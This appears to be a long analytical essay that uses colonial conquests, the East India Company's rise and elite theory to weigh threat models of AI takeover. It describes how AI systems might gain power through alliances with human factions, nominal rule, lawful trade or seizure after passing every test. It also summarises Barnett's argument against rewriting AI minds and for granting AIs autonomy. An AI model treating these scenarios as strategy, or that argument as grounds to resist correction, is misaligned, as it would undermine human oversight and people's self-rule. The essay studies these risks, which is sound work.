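Cortés marched inland towards Tenochtitlan, an island city of more than 200,000 people, and won allies among peoples who resented Aztec rule. He took the emperor hostage in his own palace and governed through him. Then he hurried back to the coast, because the Spanish authorities had sent a force twice the size of his to arrest him. Cortés defeated it and recruited the survivors. In 1520 the people of Tenochtitlan rose against the Spaniards, who fought their way out with heavy losses and took refuge in Tlaxcala, a state hostile to the Aztecs. The Spaniards captured the city the next year with a huge army of Indigenous warriors.

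Francisco Pizarro reached Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and an epidemic. He told the emperor, Atahualpa, that he came in peace, then ambushed him at their meeting and took him hostage. The Spaniards later ruled through puppet emperors. One of them, Manco Inca, escaped and led a rebellion that wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he couldn't retake the capital. The conquerors also fought one another, and they didn't fully control the region until 1572.

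The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque wanted to control trade in the Indian Ocean by seizing its most important ports. He usually had about 1,000 European soldiers, and in several battles his enemies had more cannons than he did. By 1513 he had captured Goa and Malacca, but that year he failed to take Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea. He secured Hormuz in 1515. Kokotajlo writes that Afonso had completed the plan by 1513, which overstates his progress.

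Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world quickly, even if it has few resources, knows little about the region and is internally divided. It needs better technology and strategy than its opponents, but not much better. Cortés had steel armour and guns, but his men could still be killed and had little gunpowder. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and gone home.

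He guesses that the Europeans also had better strategy and diplomacy, because they had done this sort of thing before. Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had been seizing African ports for about a century. An AI system would lack that experience, but its intelligence might make up for it. It might not need new weapons if it had better software for flying drones, hacking and persuading people. On this view, a takeover could begin long before any system had what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage.

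Several readers, including Barnett, objected that Kokotajlo had underrated the role of disease. In response, Kokotajlo limited his claim to "times of chaos & disruption", but he dropped that limit after reading three long history books.

Smallpox killed a new Aztec emperor in 1520, and an epidemic may have killed the Inca emperor whose sons were fighting over the throne when Pizarro arrived. It is hard to say how much power a society loses when it loses people. If an epidemic killed nine-tenths of an empire's 5 million inhabitants, they would go from outnumbering 500 invaders by 10,000 to one to outnumbering them by 1,000 to one, so from the numbers alone an invader's victory would still be surprising. But an empire that lost nine-tenths of its officers, farmers and messengers might lose much more than nine-tenths of its ability to act together.

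Kokotajlo's best reply is that disease played no part in Afonso's success. But Afonso captured ports and didn't try to rule whole empires, so the caveat about disease seems worth keeping for Mexico and Peru. It offers little reassurance about AI, because wars and political crises are common and also cause chaos.

### Who conquered whom?

By Kokotajlo's figures, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 Indigenous warriors for the final assault on Tenochtitlan. Spaniards therefore made up about 0.5% to 1.2% of his army. The defenders had between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors, so the two armies may have been about the same size. The Spaniards also contributed 16 cannons and 13 boats, which were useful against an island city, but their army did not defeat a force hundreds of times its size.

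Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, a review of eight books, complains that scholars have spent much of the past five centuries asking the misleading question of how a few Spaniards defeated the armies of huge empires. The historian Matthew Restall, who wrote one of the eight books, tries in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* to correct popular misconceptions, such as the belief that Indigenous people took the conquistadors for gods. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *Seven Myths*, he presents Indigenous people as pursuing their own political aims on both sides, so that the conquest was "in many respects a civil war between natives".

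Restall later criticised his own phrase "native allies" for putting the Spaniards at the centre, since local leaders often made the alliances. Stefan Rinke, another historian Dyck reviews, describes the fall of Tenochtitlan as the climax of a larger war among the peoples of the region. The Tlaxcalans joined the Spaniards because they found them useful. Some of the Aztecs' former subjects lived better for a while after the empire fell.

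In 1521 one could reasonably have said that the Tlaxcalans and their neighbours had conquered the Aztecs with Spanish help. But the Spaniards later broke their treaties and came to rule their allies too. More Spaniards kept arriving, while epidemics kept killing Indigenous people. The allies had also helped destroy their strongest potential ally in the region against Spain. The Spaniards had made up about 1% of the army but ended up with most of the power, and much of that shift came after the victory.

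This suggests a way for AI systems to take over without fighting humanity as a whole. Kokotajlo imagines a war between people with AI advisers and people without them. The side with the advisers wins, but by the end the advisers are really in charge and use the people who obey them to put down everyone else. A general who won such a war might resemble a Tlaxcalan lord in 1521, who had far more soldiers than his Spanish allies and no reason to feel conquered. Before making the alliance, the general should ask whether he or the AI systems would grow stronger afterwards, and whether he could still get rid of them five years after winning.

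On the other hand, Cortés would almost certainly have failed without Indigenous support, and AI systems that needed human help would fail if people refused it. But nearly every important group would have to refuse. The Aztecs had made enemies by conquering their neighbours and demanding tribute, so Cortés had many potential allies. AI systems could likewise start with whoever would gain most from overturning the existing order.

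### A company that became a government

In *Myths of military revolution*, the political scientist J. C. Sharman argues that before industrialisation, Europeans expanded overseas by winning local support and, above all, by deferring to powerful non-European states. He rejects the common "military revolution" explanation, which holds that constant war in Europe produced better guns, new tactics and stronger states, and that these states then conquered much of the world. He argues that European expeditions overseas lacked the features that defined the revolution in Europe.

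According to Times Higher Education's review of Sharman's *Empires of the Weak*, many colonies began as private ventures with shareholders. Europeans could trade in Asia and Africa largely because local powers, such as the Mughal and Chinese empires, allowed them to.

The English East India Company, founded in 1600, was a venture of this kind. It went to war with the Mughals in the 1680s, lost, and had to apologise and pay a fine before it could resume trading. By the mid-1700s, the Mughal Empire was falling apart. In 1757 the Company's commander, Robert Clive, led about 3,000 men, most of them Indian, against the ruler of Bengal, who had perhaps 50,000. But Mir Jafar, who led a large part of the Bengali army, had secretly agreed to hold his troops back. Clive won the Battle of Plassey, the Company made about £2.5 million from the victory, and Mir Jafar became ruler of Bengal.

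In 1765, after the Company had won another war, the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect Bengal's taxes, which formally made it his tax official. It used the money to hire more Indian soldiers, and by the 1790s it had a larger income than any Indian state. Sharman has been criticized for underrating European finance and sea power, which contributed a good deal to the Company's later conquests. That criticism seems right for the late 18th century, but the Company had gained control of Bengal's revenue with the help of Indian soldiers, bankers and conspirators.

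The Company's rise resembles several of the four cases in turn. It began by trading, owning property and making contracts with official permission, as AI systems do in the lawful rise. Bengal's rulers later kept their titles while Company officials made the important decisions, as under nominal rule. The Company also used force when that suited it. So if AI systems start by earning money legally, we can infer little from that about how they would behave once they were strong enough to ignore the law.

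But powerful traders do not always become rulers. For most of its first 150 years, the Company governed little more than its own trading settlements, and most foreign companies have never governed anyone. The Company became much more dangerous when the empire that had kept it in check weakened. Similarly, whether people could safely do business with powerful AI systems would depend partly on the strength of human institutions.

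### Possible, likely, inevitable or permanent?

These cases show that a small, weaker group can end up ruling a much larger society, at least if that society is divided. AI systems therefore probably would not need to be stronger than everyone else combined before they could take over, contrary to what some people say.

To estimate how likely such a conquest is, we would also have to count the failures. Kokotajlo denies that he picked his cases unfairly. He notes that the three conquerors came from the same small region within a few decades, that he predicted a third before he had heard of Afonso, and that the Spaniards attacked the two largest empires in the Americas and defeated both. This suggests that the victories weren't all luck. But someone who looks for a third great conqueror is likely to find one, and may overlook the would-be conquerors who died on the way.

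Many attempts at conquest failed. In 1534 Pedro de Alvarado led an expedition to seize the northern Inca lands, but many of his people died in the Andean snow and he found that another Spaniard had got there first. The Welsers, a family of German bankers, governed Venezuela from 1528 but had lost it by 1556. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the force sent to arrest Cortés, marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four of them survived.

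Nobody has a complete list of such expeditions, so we don't know how often they ended with the invaders in power. But even a low success rate can be dangerous if the attackers can keep trying. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and doesn't affect the others, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. In reality the attempts do affect one another, because both sides learn. The history of empire therefore can't give us a probability for an AI takeover, though it suggests that surviving one attempt doesn't make a society safe from later ones.

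Japan is a good example of defenders learning. The Japanese first saw European firearms when Portuguese castaways brought them, and according to HistoryNet, they quickly reorganised their armies around them. By the Battle of Nagashino in 1575, they were fighting as skilfully as any army in the West, and no European power conquered them. Siam, now Thailand, also avoided colonisation. Ethiopia destroyed an invading Italian army in 1896 and stayed independent for another 40 years.

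Conquest was therefore not inevitable for any particular society. But these countries were exceptions. By 1914, European states and their former colonies ruled most of the world's land. Some of the societies that fell could have saved themselves by acting differently. It is harder to see how all of them could have, since they had no way to coordinate and many didn't know the others existed. People facing AI can at least talk to one another.

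Most colonial rule has ended. In 1945 about 750 million people, almost a third of humanity, lived in territories that didn't govern themselves, and fewer than 2 million do today. Sharman argues that Europeans didn't win in the end, because they lost their empires.

Empires have usually been temporary, but the transfers of land and power they caused have often been permanent. Spain ruled Mexico for 300 years. Many of the leaders who won Mexico's independence were of Spanish descent, and nobody restored the Aztec state. In the United States and Australia, settlers became the majority and stayed, and Indigenous peoples have recovered only a small part of what they lost.

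The way empires ended is another reason to worry about AI. At the height of British rule in India, about 1,000 senior civil servants, nearly all of them British, governed some 300 million people. Indians did most of the clerical work, policing and soldiering, so they could make the country ungovernable by refusing to do it. Colonial rule also became harder to afford after two world wars, and many voters in Europe no longer wanted to pay for it. A government that ran on AI labour wouldn't depend on its subjects' work. Kulveit and his colleagues worry that modern states could stop depending on their citizens in the same way.

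### What colonial rule did to people

The worst colonial governments killed enormous numbers of people. King Leopold II of Belgium privately owned the Congo Free State from 1885 to 1908. His agents forced villagers to collect rubber, and soldiers killed people or cut off their hands when a village missed its quota. Nobody had counted the population beforehand, so the death toll is very uncertain. The historian Jan Vansina judged that the population fell by at least half between 1880 and 1920. Since about 10 million people were left in the 1920s, this would mean a loss of at least 10 million, including deaths from disease and hunger and children who were never born. Other estimates of the death toll range from about 1.5 million to 15 million.

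Economists have tried to measure what colonial rule did to later generations. They usually compare places that experienced more or less of some colonial policy, because they can't observe how Peru or Java would have turned out if no European had ever reached them.

In Peru and Bolivia, the policy was forced mining. From 1573 to 1812, under a system called the mita, the Spanish authorities made certain districts send a seventh of their adult men each year to the silver mines at Potosí or the mercury mines at Huancavelica. Dell (2010), in *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita*, used a method called regression discontinuity to compare places on either side of the boundary of the area that had to send men. Places just inside and just outside the boundary should be alike in most other ways, so a sudden difference there is probably due to the policy.

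The difference is still large two centuries after the mita ended. Households in the former mita districts consume about 25% less, and the share of children with stunted growth is about six percentage points higher. Dell traces part of the effect to land and public services. The mita districts historically had fewer large landowners and less education. Today they have worse road connections, and their residents are much more likely to be subsistence farmers.

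*The Development Effects Of The Extractive Colonial Economy* (Dell and Olken, 2018) found almost the opposite in Java. From the 1830s to the 1870s, the Dutch forced villagers there to grow sugar cane, then processed it in 94 water-powered factories and exported it. This Cultivation System also covered coffee and other crops, and at its peak it supplied more than a third of the Dutch government's revenue. The study examined the places where the sugar factories had stood.

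The Dutch might have chosen places that would have become rich anyway, so Dell and Olken looked for other places where the factories could have gone. Each factory needed a river for power and enough suitable land around it, so moving one upstream would have meant moving its neighbours too. They generated 1,000 alternative arrangements to compare with the real one. People who live within a few kilometres of a real site now consume about 10% more than people more than 10 kilometres away, after subtracting the small difference found around the alternative sites. They are also more likely to work in manufacturing or shops, and have more schooling.

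Dell and Olken also compared villages on either side of the boundaries of the sugar-growing areas. The villages that had to grow cane now have 10% to 15% more land set aside for public use, and their residents are better educated. Dell and Olken suggest that income from this land helped pay for schools. People in these villages are no poorer than people just outside the boundaries.

They offer two likely reasons for the contrast with Peru. Raw cane is heavy and spoils quickly, so the Dutch had to process it near the fields, and other industries grew up around the factories. The Dutch also built roads and railways to take the sugar to port. The mita took men to distant mines and left much less industry and infrastructure behind. The Belgians in the Congo also built little, because rubber needed hardly any processing before export.

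Feyrer and Sacerdote (2007), in *Colonialism and Modern Income*, asked more broadly whether islands that spent longer as colonies are richer today, using data on 81 islands in the Atlantic, Pacific and Indian Oceans. Colonial powers might have taken the most promising islands first and kept them longest, which could make a simple comparison misleading, so the study used differences in wind between islands. Sailing ships tended to follow steady winds, so wind helped determine which islands Europeans reached and settled, but it should have little direct effect on an island's income now. Guam, for example, was on the Spanish route from Mexico to the Philippines and became a watering stop, while Spain mostly ignored Pohnpei, where the winds are calm.

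In the study, longer colonial rule went with higher income. An earlier version associated each extra century as a colony with about 45% more income per person in 2000. If the effect compounds, two extra centuries would roughly double an island's income (1.45 × 1.45 ≈ 2.1). Years of colonial rule in the 16th and 17th centuries helped less than later years.

The result is hard to interpret. Steady winds brought traders, missionaries and settlers as well as governors, so the method can't easily separate the effects of colonial rule from the effects of everything else that came by ship. The people who now earn the higher incomes may also have little connection to the people Europeans conquered. In the Caribbean, colonists enslaved the original inhabitants, many of whom died, and then brought in enslaved Africans to work on the plantations. In 1789 the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti,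 had 455,000 enslaved Black people and 40,000 white people.

### Does later income justify conquest?

None of these studies shows that colonial rule was good for the people who lived under it. Dell and Olken say they aren't judging colonialism as a whole, and they think the sugar system probably did great harm to the people it coerced. A secondary school that opened in 1980 did not help the villagers who had to grow cane for the Dutch in 1840.

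Suppose a company drives a family off its farm, builds a factory there and makes the family work in it without pay. Eighty years later, the family's great-grandchildren earn 10% more than people in the next valley. The company still wronged the family, and the people it wronged did not receive those gains. We also don't know whether the great-grandchildren are better off than they would have been if the company had never come. The family might have bought machines and built its own factory, as many people did in Japan, which industrialised without becoming a colony.

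Even if Dell had found no difference between the two sides of the mita boundary, Spain would still have forced men to work in its mines for more than two centuries. Long-run income is useful evidence about long-run welfare, but it can't show whether the rulers had any right to rule or whether their subjects were free in Pettit's sense.

Similarly, people under AI rule might be rich, and that would matter a great deal, but it wouldn't settle whether it was acceptable for AI systems to take power. The Javanese were also able to make use of the factories, roads and railways partly because the Dutch eventually left. People under permanent AI rule might never control what their rulers had built.

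### How AI systems differ from conquerors

People design AI systems, choose what to train them on and can test them before giving them any authority, whereas nobody in Mexico had any say in how Cortés grew up or what he wanted. This difference is probably the strongest reason to expect AI to turn out better than the conquistadors did. Barnett's hope that systems trained on human writing will share some human values also depends on people's ability to shape AI. But that ability helps only as far as training and testing work, and in the seizure case the AI systems had passed every test.

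The conquistadors also had a home country that the Aztecs and Incas couldn't reach. AI systems, by contrast, run on computers that people own and supply with electricity. At least at first, humans could cut them off much more easily than the Incas could have stopped ships from leaving Spain. This advantage would shrink if AI systems came to run the power stations, or if people depended on them too much to switch them off.

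In other respects AI systems would be in a stronger position. Cortés had to wait for reinforcements to arrive by sea, whereas an AI system that controls enough computers can copy itself in minutes. He also knew almost nothing about Mexico and relied on interpreters such as Malintzin, an enslaved Indigenous woman, to negotiate. AI systems already speak our languages and have learned from an enormous amount of our writing, including many histories of conquest.

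People can also read those histories, and this may matter more. If Kokotajlo is right that the conquistadors won partly because their opponents had never faced anything similar, we are better prepared than the Aztecs were. We have centuries of examples of small groups exploiting larger ones, and we are discussing the danger before it arrives. But people who know about a danger may still not act on it, especially if some of them expect to gain from an alliance.

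The conquistadors fought one another and still won, so divisions among AI systems would not necessarily prevent a takeover. Divisions among invaders protect the people being invaded only if those people can use them, for example by winning over one side. Humans might manage this better than the Incas did if some of the AI systems remained under human control.

Perhaps the most important difference is that AI systems may not need human labour. Most colonial rulers did, which gave them some reason to keep their subjects alive, though this gave people little protection in the Congo. Many settlers in North America and south-eastern Australia mainly wanted land and had little use for the people already living on it. They drove these people out or killed them, and the settlers' descendants still live there. If AI systems wanted land and energy but had no use for human workers, and nothing in their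 values or in human institutions held them back, these settler colonies would be a closer comparison than Java or British India.

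## Do elites already rule, so that AI rule would change little?

If most people have always lived under rulers they couldn't control, AI rule might be just another change of rulers. Many villages in central Mexico, for example, paid tribute to the Aztecs before 1521 and to Spaniards afterwards. One person who disagreed with Kulveit's criticism of Mechanize said that most people are already disempowered, and that denying this would take a very odd definition of the word.

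Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. Most people have little control over their government now.
2. A small group rules every large society, so most people will never have much control.
3. People who have little control lose little when someone else replaces their rulers.

If all three claims are true, replacing human rulers with AI rulers would not make most people much worse off. The first two have some merit. The third is much weaker, because people's lives depend on how much say they have and also on what their rulers want and need.

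### The iron law of oligarchy

The idea that a few always rule comes mainly from three writers of the late 19th and early 20th centuries. Gaetano Mosca, an Italian political scientist, argued in *The Ruling Class* (1896) that every society has a small class that rules and a large one that obeys. The small class rules because it is organised and can deal with its opponents one at a time. It also justifies its position with a doctrine, such as the divine right of kings or the will of the people.

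The economist Vilfredo Pareto added that no elite lasts. Ruling families run short of talent or lose the nerve to use force, and able people from below take their place. He called this the circulation of elites. In his view, a revolution replaces one small group of rulers with another.

Robert Michels explained how this could happen even in a group that believed in equality. His book *Political Parties* (1911) drew mainly on the German Social Democratic Party, to which he had belonged. A party with hundreds of thousands of members can't gather them all to debate every decision, so it elects delegates and hires full-time officials. The officials learn to run campaigns and negotiate, which ordinary members have no time to do. They also control the party's newspapers, its money and the agenda of its meetings. Most members are grateful or not very interested, and keep re-electing them. After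 some years the party can't manage without its officials. The officials depend on the party for a living, so they start to put its survival ahead of its original aims. Michels called this the iron law of oligarchy.

The law has at least one well-known exception. In *Union Democracy* (1956), Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman described an American printers' union in which two rival parties had competed for decades and members regularly voted their leaders out. The economist Joseph Schumpeter thought democracy worked the same way, with voters not governing but choosing between teams of people who want to govern. His view is consistent with much of what Mosca said, but it leaves rulers with a reason to care what voters think, because voters can remove them.

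Dahl complained in 1958 that elite theorists rarely said what would prove them wrong. His test for whether an elite rules was to identify its members, find a fair sample of important decisions on which they disagree with other people, and see whether they regularly get their way. He then studied New Haven, Connecticut, in *Who Governs?* (1961), and found that different people had influence over redevelopment, schools and party nominations. His view that power is spread among many competing groups is called pluralism. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied that powerful people can also keep an issue from coming up for a decision, which a study of decisions will miss.

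### Whose wishes become law?

Gilens and Page, in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), applied something close to Dahl's test to the whole United States. They used 1,779 questions from national surveys between 1981 and 2002, each asking whether people favoured a specific policy change. For each question, they estimated support among people with middle incomes, to represent average citizens. They did the same for people at the 90th income percentile, with household incomes of about $146,000 a year in 2012 dollars, as a stand-in for economic elites. Then they checked whether the government made the change within four years.

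They also scored the position of powerful interest groups, such as business lobbies and trade unions. If F groups favour a change and O groups oppose it, with each lukewarm group counted as half, the score is ln(F + 1) − ln(O + 1). Because of the logarithms, each group that joins a side changes the score less than the one before it.

A regression then estimated how strongly each set of preferences predicted policy, first alone and then with the other two held constant. All three measures run from 0 to 1, so the coefficients are roughly comparable.

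| Preferences of... | Coefficient alone | Coefficient with the others held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Average citizens no longer appear to influence policy once the regression accounts for what affluent people want. The two groups usually want the same things (the correlation is 0.78 after correcting for survey error), so a government that listened only to the affluent would often still do what average citizens wanted. With other preferences held neutral, a proposal had about a 30% chance of adoption whether few or many average citizens wanted it, but its chance rose from 18% when one in five affluent people favoured it to 45% when four in five did.

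Bashir (2015) doubted that a regression could separate two groups with such similar preferences. He simulated data in which average citizens had a coefficient of about 0.4, and the regression still found that they had essentially no influence in more than 20% of trials. Gilens replied that Bashir had kept only the roughly 5% of simulated datasets that most resembled the real data in certain respects, and that average citizens looked unusually weak in these. Without this filter or another step that shrank the coefficients, the misleading result appeared in less than 1% of trials. Gilens seems to be right about this.

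Bashir also pointed out that the two income groups took opposite sides on only 185 questions, and that average citizens got their way on 47% of them. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien likewise found that when the rich and the middle disagreed, the rich won only slightly more often. The poor did a little worse, mostly because the middle and the rich together blocked changes that the poor wanted.

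But people can win without having influence. Suppose Congress ignores everyone and adopts 30% of proposals at random. If average citizens oppose 60 out of 100 disputed proposals and support the other 40, they will get their way on 54 (60 × 0.7 + 40 × 0.3). In the real data, most proposals failed, and average citizens opposed change more often than the affluent when the two disagreed. So if neither group had influence, average citizens should have won slightly more than half the time. They won 47% of the time, which is weak evidence of an advantage for the affluent.

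Enns, in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), argued that even when middle-income and affluent people differ in how much they support proposals, they tend to rank them in the same order. Suppose 72% of middle-income people want more money for schools and 52% want a higher minimum wage, while the figures for the affluent are 60% and 40%. A government that can do only one will choose schools, whichever group it listens to. Enns found that policy ended up about where we would expect if politicians had followed middle-income people and ignored the affluent. Gilens replied in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* that getting what you want is different from having influence, and he didn't think the overlap was large enough to keep the middle class satisfied. Enns answered in *Reconsidering the Middle* that he had never claimed the middle class was consistently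 satisfied.

Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, criticised the method, used in Gilens's other work, of studying only the questions on which two income groups' support differed by more than 10 percentage points. This can produce Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in each part of the data disappears in the combined data. The invented figures below show how.

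| Bill | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| B | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| C | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| D | 70% | 50% | 40% |

The affluent like bills A and B more than the poor do, and the poor like C and D more. Within each pair, the bill with more support among the poor is more likely to pass. Across all four, though, the average chance of passing is 40% whether 30%, 50% or 70% of the poor are in favour, while it rises from 30% to 50% as support among the affluent grows.

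These figures could come from a Congress that listens only to the affluent, or from one that responds equally to the poor and the affluent but has some other reason to pass the kinds of bill the affluent prefer. Enns concludes that we can't determine from Gilens's data whether policy responds more to one income group than another. He finds that policy follows the views of the public as a whole, even after accounting for interest groups.

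In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires of the low- and middle-income citizens”?* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman asked Enns whether Gilens had really been so wrong, since Enns's own paper reports that proposals are more likely to become law if the affluent like them more than other people do. Enns answered that if this is an advantage, it works in a completely different way. None of this measures the power of billionaires, because "affluent" here means around the 90th percentile of income, which is about where a family with two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, falls.

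So average Americans probably have less influence than richer ones, but nobody has shown that they have none. And even if Gilens and Page are right, average citizens often get what they want because the people with influence want it too. Rich and middle-income people both want safe streets and clean water, and most have parents who will need care. AI rulers might have much less in common with us. If so, people without influence would lose out on many more issues than the roughly one in ten on which the two income groups took opposite sides.

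### What rulers have needed from people

Rulers have also had practical reasons to look after people whose wishes they didn't share. The sociologist Charles Tilly traced many of these reasons to war. In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), he argued that rulers needed larger armies to survive, and therefore more men, money and food. Their subjects hid harvests, rioted against taxes and deserted. Bargaining was often easier than forcing everyone to obey, so rulers made concessions, such as letting assemblies approve taxes. After the French Revolution, states raised huge armies from their own citizens, which gave those citizens more bargaining power. Tilly thought many newer states had done less of this bargaining because foreign allies gave their armies weapons and money.

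Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson gave a similar explanation for the spread of voting in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000). In their model, the poor can sometimes threaten a revolution, and the rich would rather share some wealth than face one. But nobody believes the rich will keep sharing once the danger has passed.

Suppose the poor would call off a revolution in return for benefits worth an average of 10 a year. The rich can pay 20 in a year when revolution threatens, but this happens only one year in five, and they will pay nothing in the other four. That averages only 4 a year, so the poor would do better to revolt. Giving the poor the vote solves the problem, because they can then tax the rich in quiet years too.

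Britain fits this account fairly well. After serious riots in 1831, Parliament passed the Reform Act of 1832, which raised the number of voters from about 500,000 to 800,000. Other cases fit less well, such as New Zealand, which gave women the vote in 1893 when no one there was threatening a revolution.

If AI systems could put down any revolt, the rich in this example would not need to fear one in any year and would have no reason to pay even the 4. They would also have less reason to respect the votes they had already conceded.

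Oil-rich states are a partial test of this, because their governments can fund themselves from oil instead of taxing people's work. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to the Mechanize essay, cites the tendency of such governments to neglect their people, known as the "resource curse", as a reason to worry about AI. Its writer largely accepts technological determinism.

The evidence is mixed on whether oil makes countries less democratic. The political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that the ones more reliant on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over a much longer period and found that they didn't generally become less democratic as their oil income grew.

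Oil states also differ widely in how they treat their people. In Equatorial Guinea, the ruling family became rich while most people stayed poor. Kuwait gives its citizens free health care and a good chance of a government job. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found a major oilfield in 1969, and it has remained one. A government that doesn't need its citizens' work can therefore still serve them well. Norway's example suggests that it helps to have strong institutions before the money arrives, and the same may be true of AI.

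### Labour or violence?

Kulveit and one of his readers disagreed about which kind of dependence on ordinary people protects them. The reader argued that the powerful have always needed the labour of the masses and have usually treated them badly anyway. On this view, their treatment improved because firearms made mass armies worthwhile, and it will get worse again when AI weapons make those armies useless. By then, it would make little difference whether humans or AI systems were in charge.

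Kulveit replied that one kind of power can often be used to gain another. For example, a state funded by oil can hire mercenaries to control its population. He added that modern armies are already small and could crush much larger protests than they do, but economic interests and culture hold them back. The reader answered that Russia still needs people to fire its guns.

History gives each of them some support. Slave owners in the American South depended completely on the labour of people they treated terribly. In Qatar today, foreigners do about nine-tenths of the work and have no vote, while citizens live comfortably even though the economy needs their work much less. But in South Africa, strikes by the Black workers on whom the mines and factories depended helped to end apartheid, even though the white government had a far stronger army than its opponents.

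People seem to gain protection from their labour only if they can refuse to work, and from their numbers only if they can organise. Qatar's citizens are comfortable for other reasons, because there are only a few hundred thousand of them, they share a religion and often family ties with their rulers, and gas revenue makes it cheap to keep them happy. Barnett expects AI to make humans cheap to provide for too, because the economy will be much larger. But gas revenue hasn't given Qatar's foreign workers the same comfort, so abundance isn't enough unless the rulers also regard people as their own or have some reason to fear them.

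The dispute may matter less for AI than it seems. A robot that can do a miner's job could probably do much of a soldier's job too, so people might lose both kinds of protection at about the same time.

### The aristocrats who lost their rank

Barnett draws a more hopeful lesson from the 18th-century aristocrats whom industrialists overtook. The aristocrats might have stayed on top for a few more decades if they had tried to stop the industrial revolution. But many of them benefited from industry as individuals, and some became industrialists. Humans could likewise gain from AI while their share of wealth and influence falls, and Barnett suggests that some might upload their minds to computers and join the AI systems.

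The comparison works well for Britain. The Duke of Bridgewater opened a canal in 1761 to carry coal from his mines to Manchester, and made a fortune. Families who owned fields on the edge of London became very rich as the city grew. Landowners still dominated British governments well into the second half of the 19th century, and the House of Lords could block most laws until 1911. Their descendants had to share power, but they got antibiotics and central heating, and an ordinary British person today can expect to live longer than most dukes did in 1780.

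The example of dukes who are still rich works less well for much of Europe, because it overlooks the families who lost everything. Nobles made up about 2% of Europe's population in the 18th century, and most of their descendants aren't rich landowners today. Russia's nobles lost their estates after the revolution of 1917, and many of them were killed or fled. Communist governments took the land of aristocrats across eastern Europe after 1945.

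The British aristocracy also declined over more than a century. A landowner in 1800 could expect to remain one for life, and his grandchildren had time to move into banking. In the scenario Barnett described in 2023, AI goes from producing 10% of economic output to nearly all of it within one to ten years. That change would mostly displace people already alive, who would have little time to find a new position.

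Another difference is that the rising industrialists were human. They drank the same water and caught the same diseases as the aristocrats, and they wanted to join the aristocracy. They bought country houses and sent their sons to the same schools. In 1895 Consuelo Vanderbilt, a railway heiress, married the Duke of Marlborough, and her fortune helped restore his palace. Industrialists also needed landowners for a long time, since they had to buy land for their railways and get Parliament's permission to build them. AI systems might need human consent at first, but they would need it less as they came to run the economy. Unless uploading turns out to be possible, humans will have no way to marry into the new class or raise children who belong to it.

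Most people own little and live by working, so English villagers who lost their common land may be a closer comparison than aristocrats. Between about 1760 and 1830, Parliament allowed landowners to enclose large areas where villagers had grazed animals and gathered firewood. Enclosure probably made farming more productive, and later generations became much richer, but many of the villagers became poor labourers and stayed poor. They still had work to sell, and their descendants used strikes and eventually votes to win a share of the new wealth. People whose work AI had made worthless would already need property or secure political rights to get a share.

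### Does elite theory make AI rule inevitable or harmless?

Elite theory gives little reason to think AI rule is inevitable. Mosca, Pareto and Michels claimed that a minority will always rule, but this doesn't settle whether that minority will be human or AI. AI systems own nothing and hold no office, and the present elite has strong reasons to keep it that way. This weakens the case for AI rule based on Pareto's circulation of elites, in which more capable newcomers replace declining rulers.

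Michels comes closest to arguing for inevitability. The party members he studied came to depend on their officials much as humans come to depend on AI in the nominal-rule case. But the printers avoided oligarchy by keeping rival leaders who could expose each other's failings, and people might similarly have competing AI systems check one another's advice. The number of people who share political power has also grown enormously since 1832, so no law of nature fixes it.

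Elite theory also doesn't show that AI rule would do little harm. A few people govern in democracies and dictatorships alike, but even weak control over them can make a great difference. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no functioning democracy with a free press had ever had a major famine, while tens of millions of people starved in China between 1959 and 1961 under a government they couldn't vote out.

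People would also lose more than their votes under AI rule. Humans who seized power with AI's help would no longer need other people's work, but they would still share some wants with everyone else. AI rulers might not need people's work or share any of their wants. People might still do well if the AI systems cared about them, or if human institutions could still restrain those systems. We can't judge from history how likely that is, because every ruling class so far has depended on other people.

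## Would a peaceful and lawful takeover be acceptable?

Barnett (2025), in *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, thinks an AI takeover would probably be acceptable if people transferred power willingly through law and trade. He describes a peaceful version in which humans lose most of their share of wealth, prestige and decision-making but go on living alongside AI systems to the benefit of both. He wouldn't call a takeover peaceful if AI systems stole humanity's wealth, heated the atmosphere until people couldn't survive, or subverted law and politics so completely that humans lost all their rights.

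These exclusions make his view more reasonable but harder to apply, because whether a handover counts as peaceful then depends partly on what AI systems do afterwards, perhaps for centuries. A voter deciding whether to support a handover can see that nobody is using force today, but she also needs to know how likely it is to stay peaceful.

Barnett begins his moral argument by comparing AI systems to children. Parents let a child grow up, gain an adult's freedoms and perhaps become powerful, and he sees no reason to deny the same freedoms to an AI system with an equally sophisticated mind. He also imagines parents who order a genetically engineered child to serve them and have its mind rewritten if it develops wishes of its own, even a harmless wish to collect paperclips. Most people would find this horrifying, yet he thinks many alignment researchers propose treating AI systems in much the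 same way. Both comparisons assume that AI systems can matter morally, which is a separate question. Barnett still favours granting freedoms gradually, because people have long experience with how children turn out but none with advanced AI.

### Robots like us

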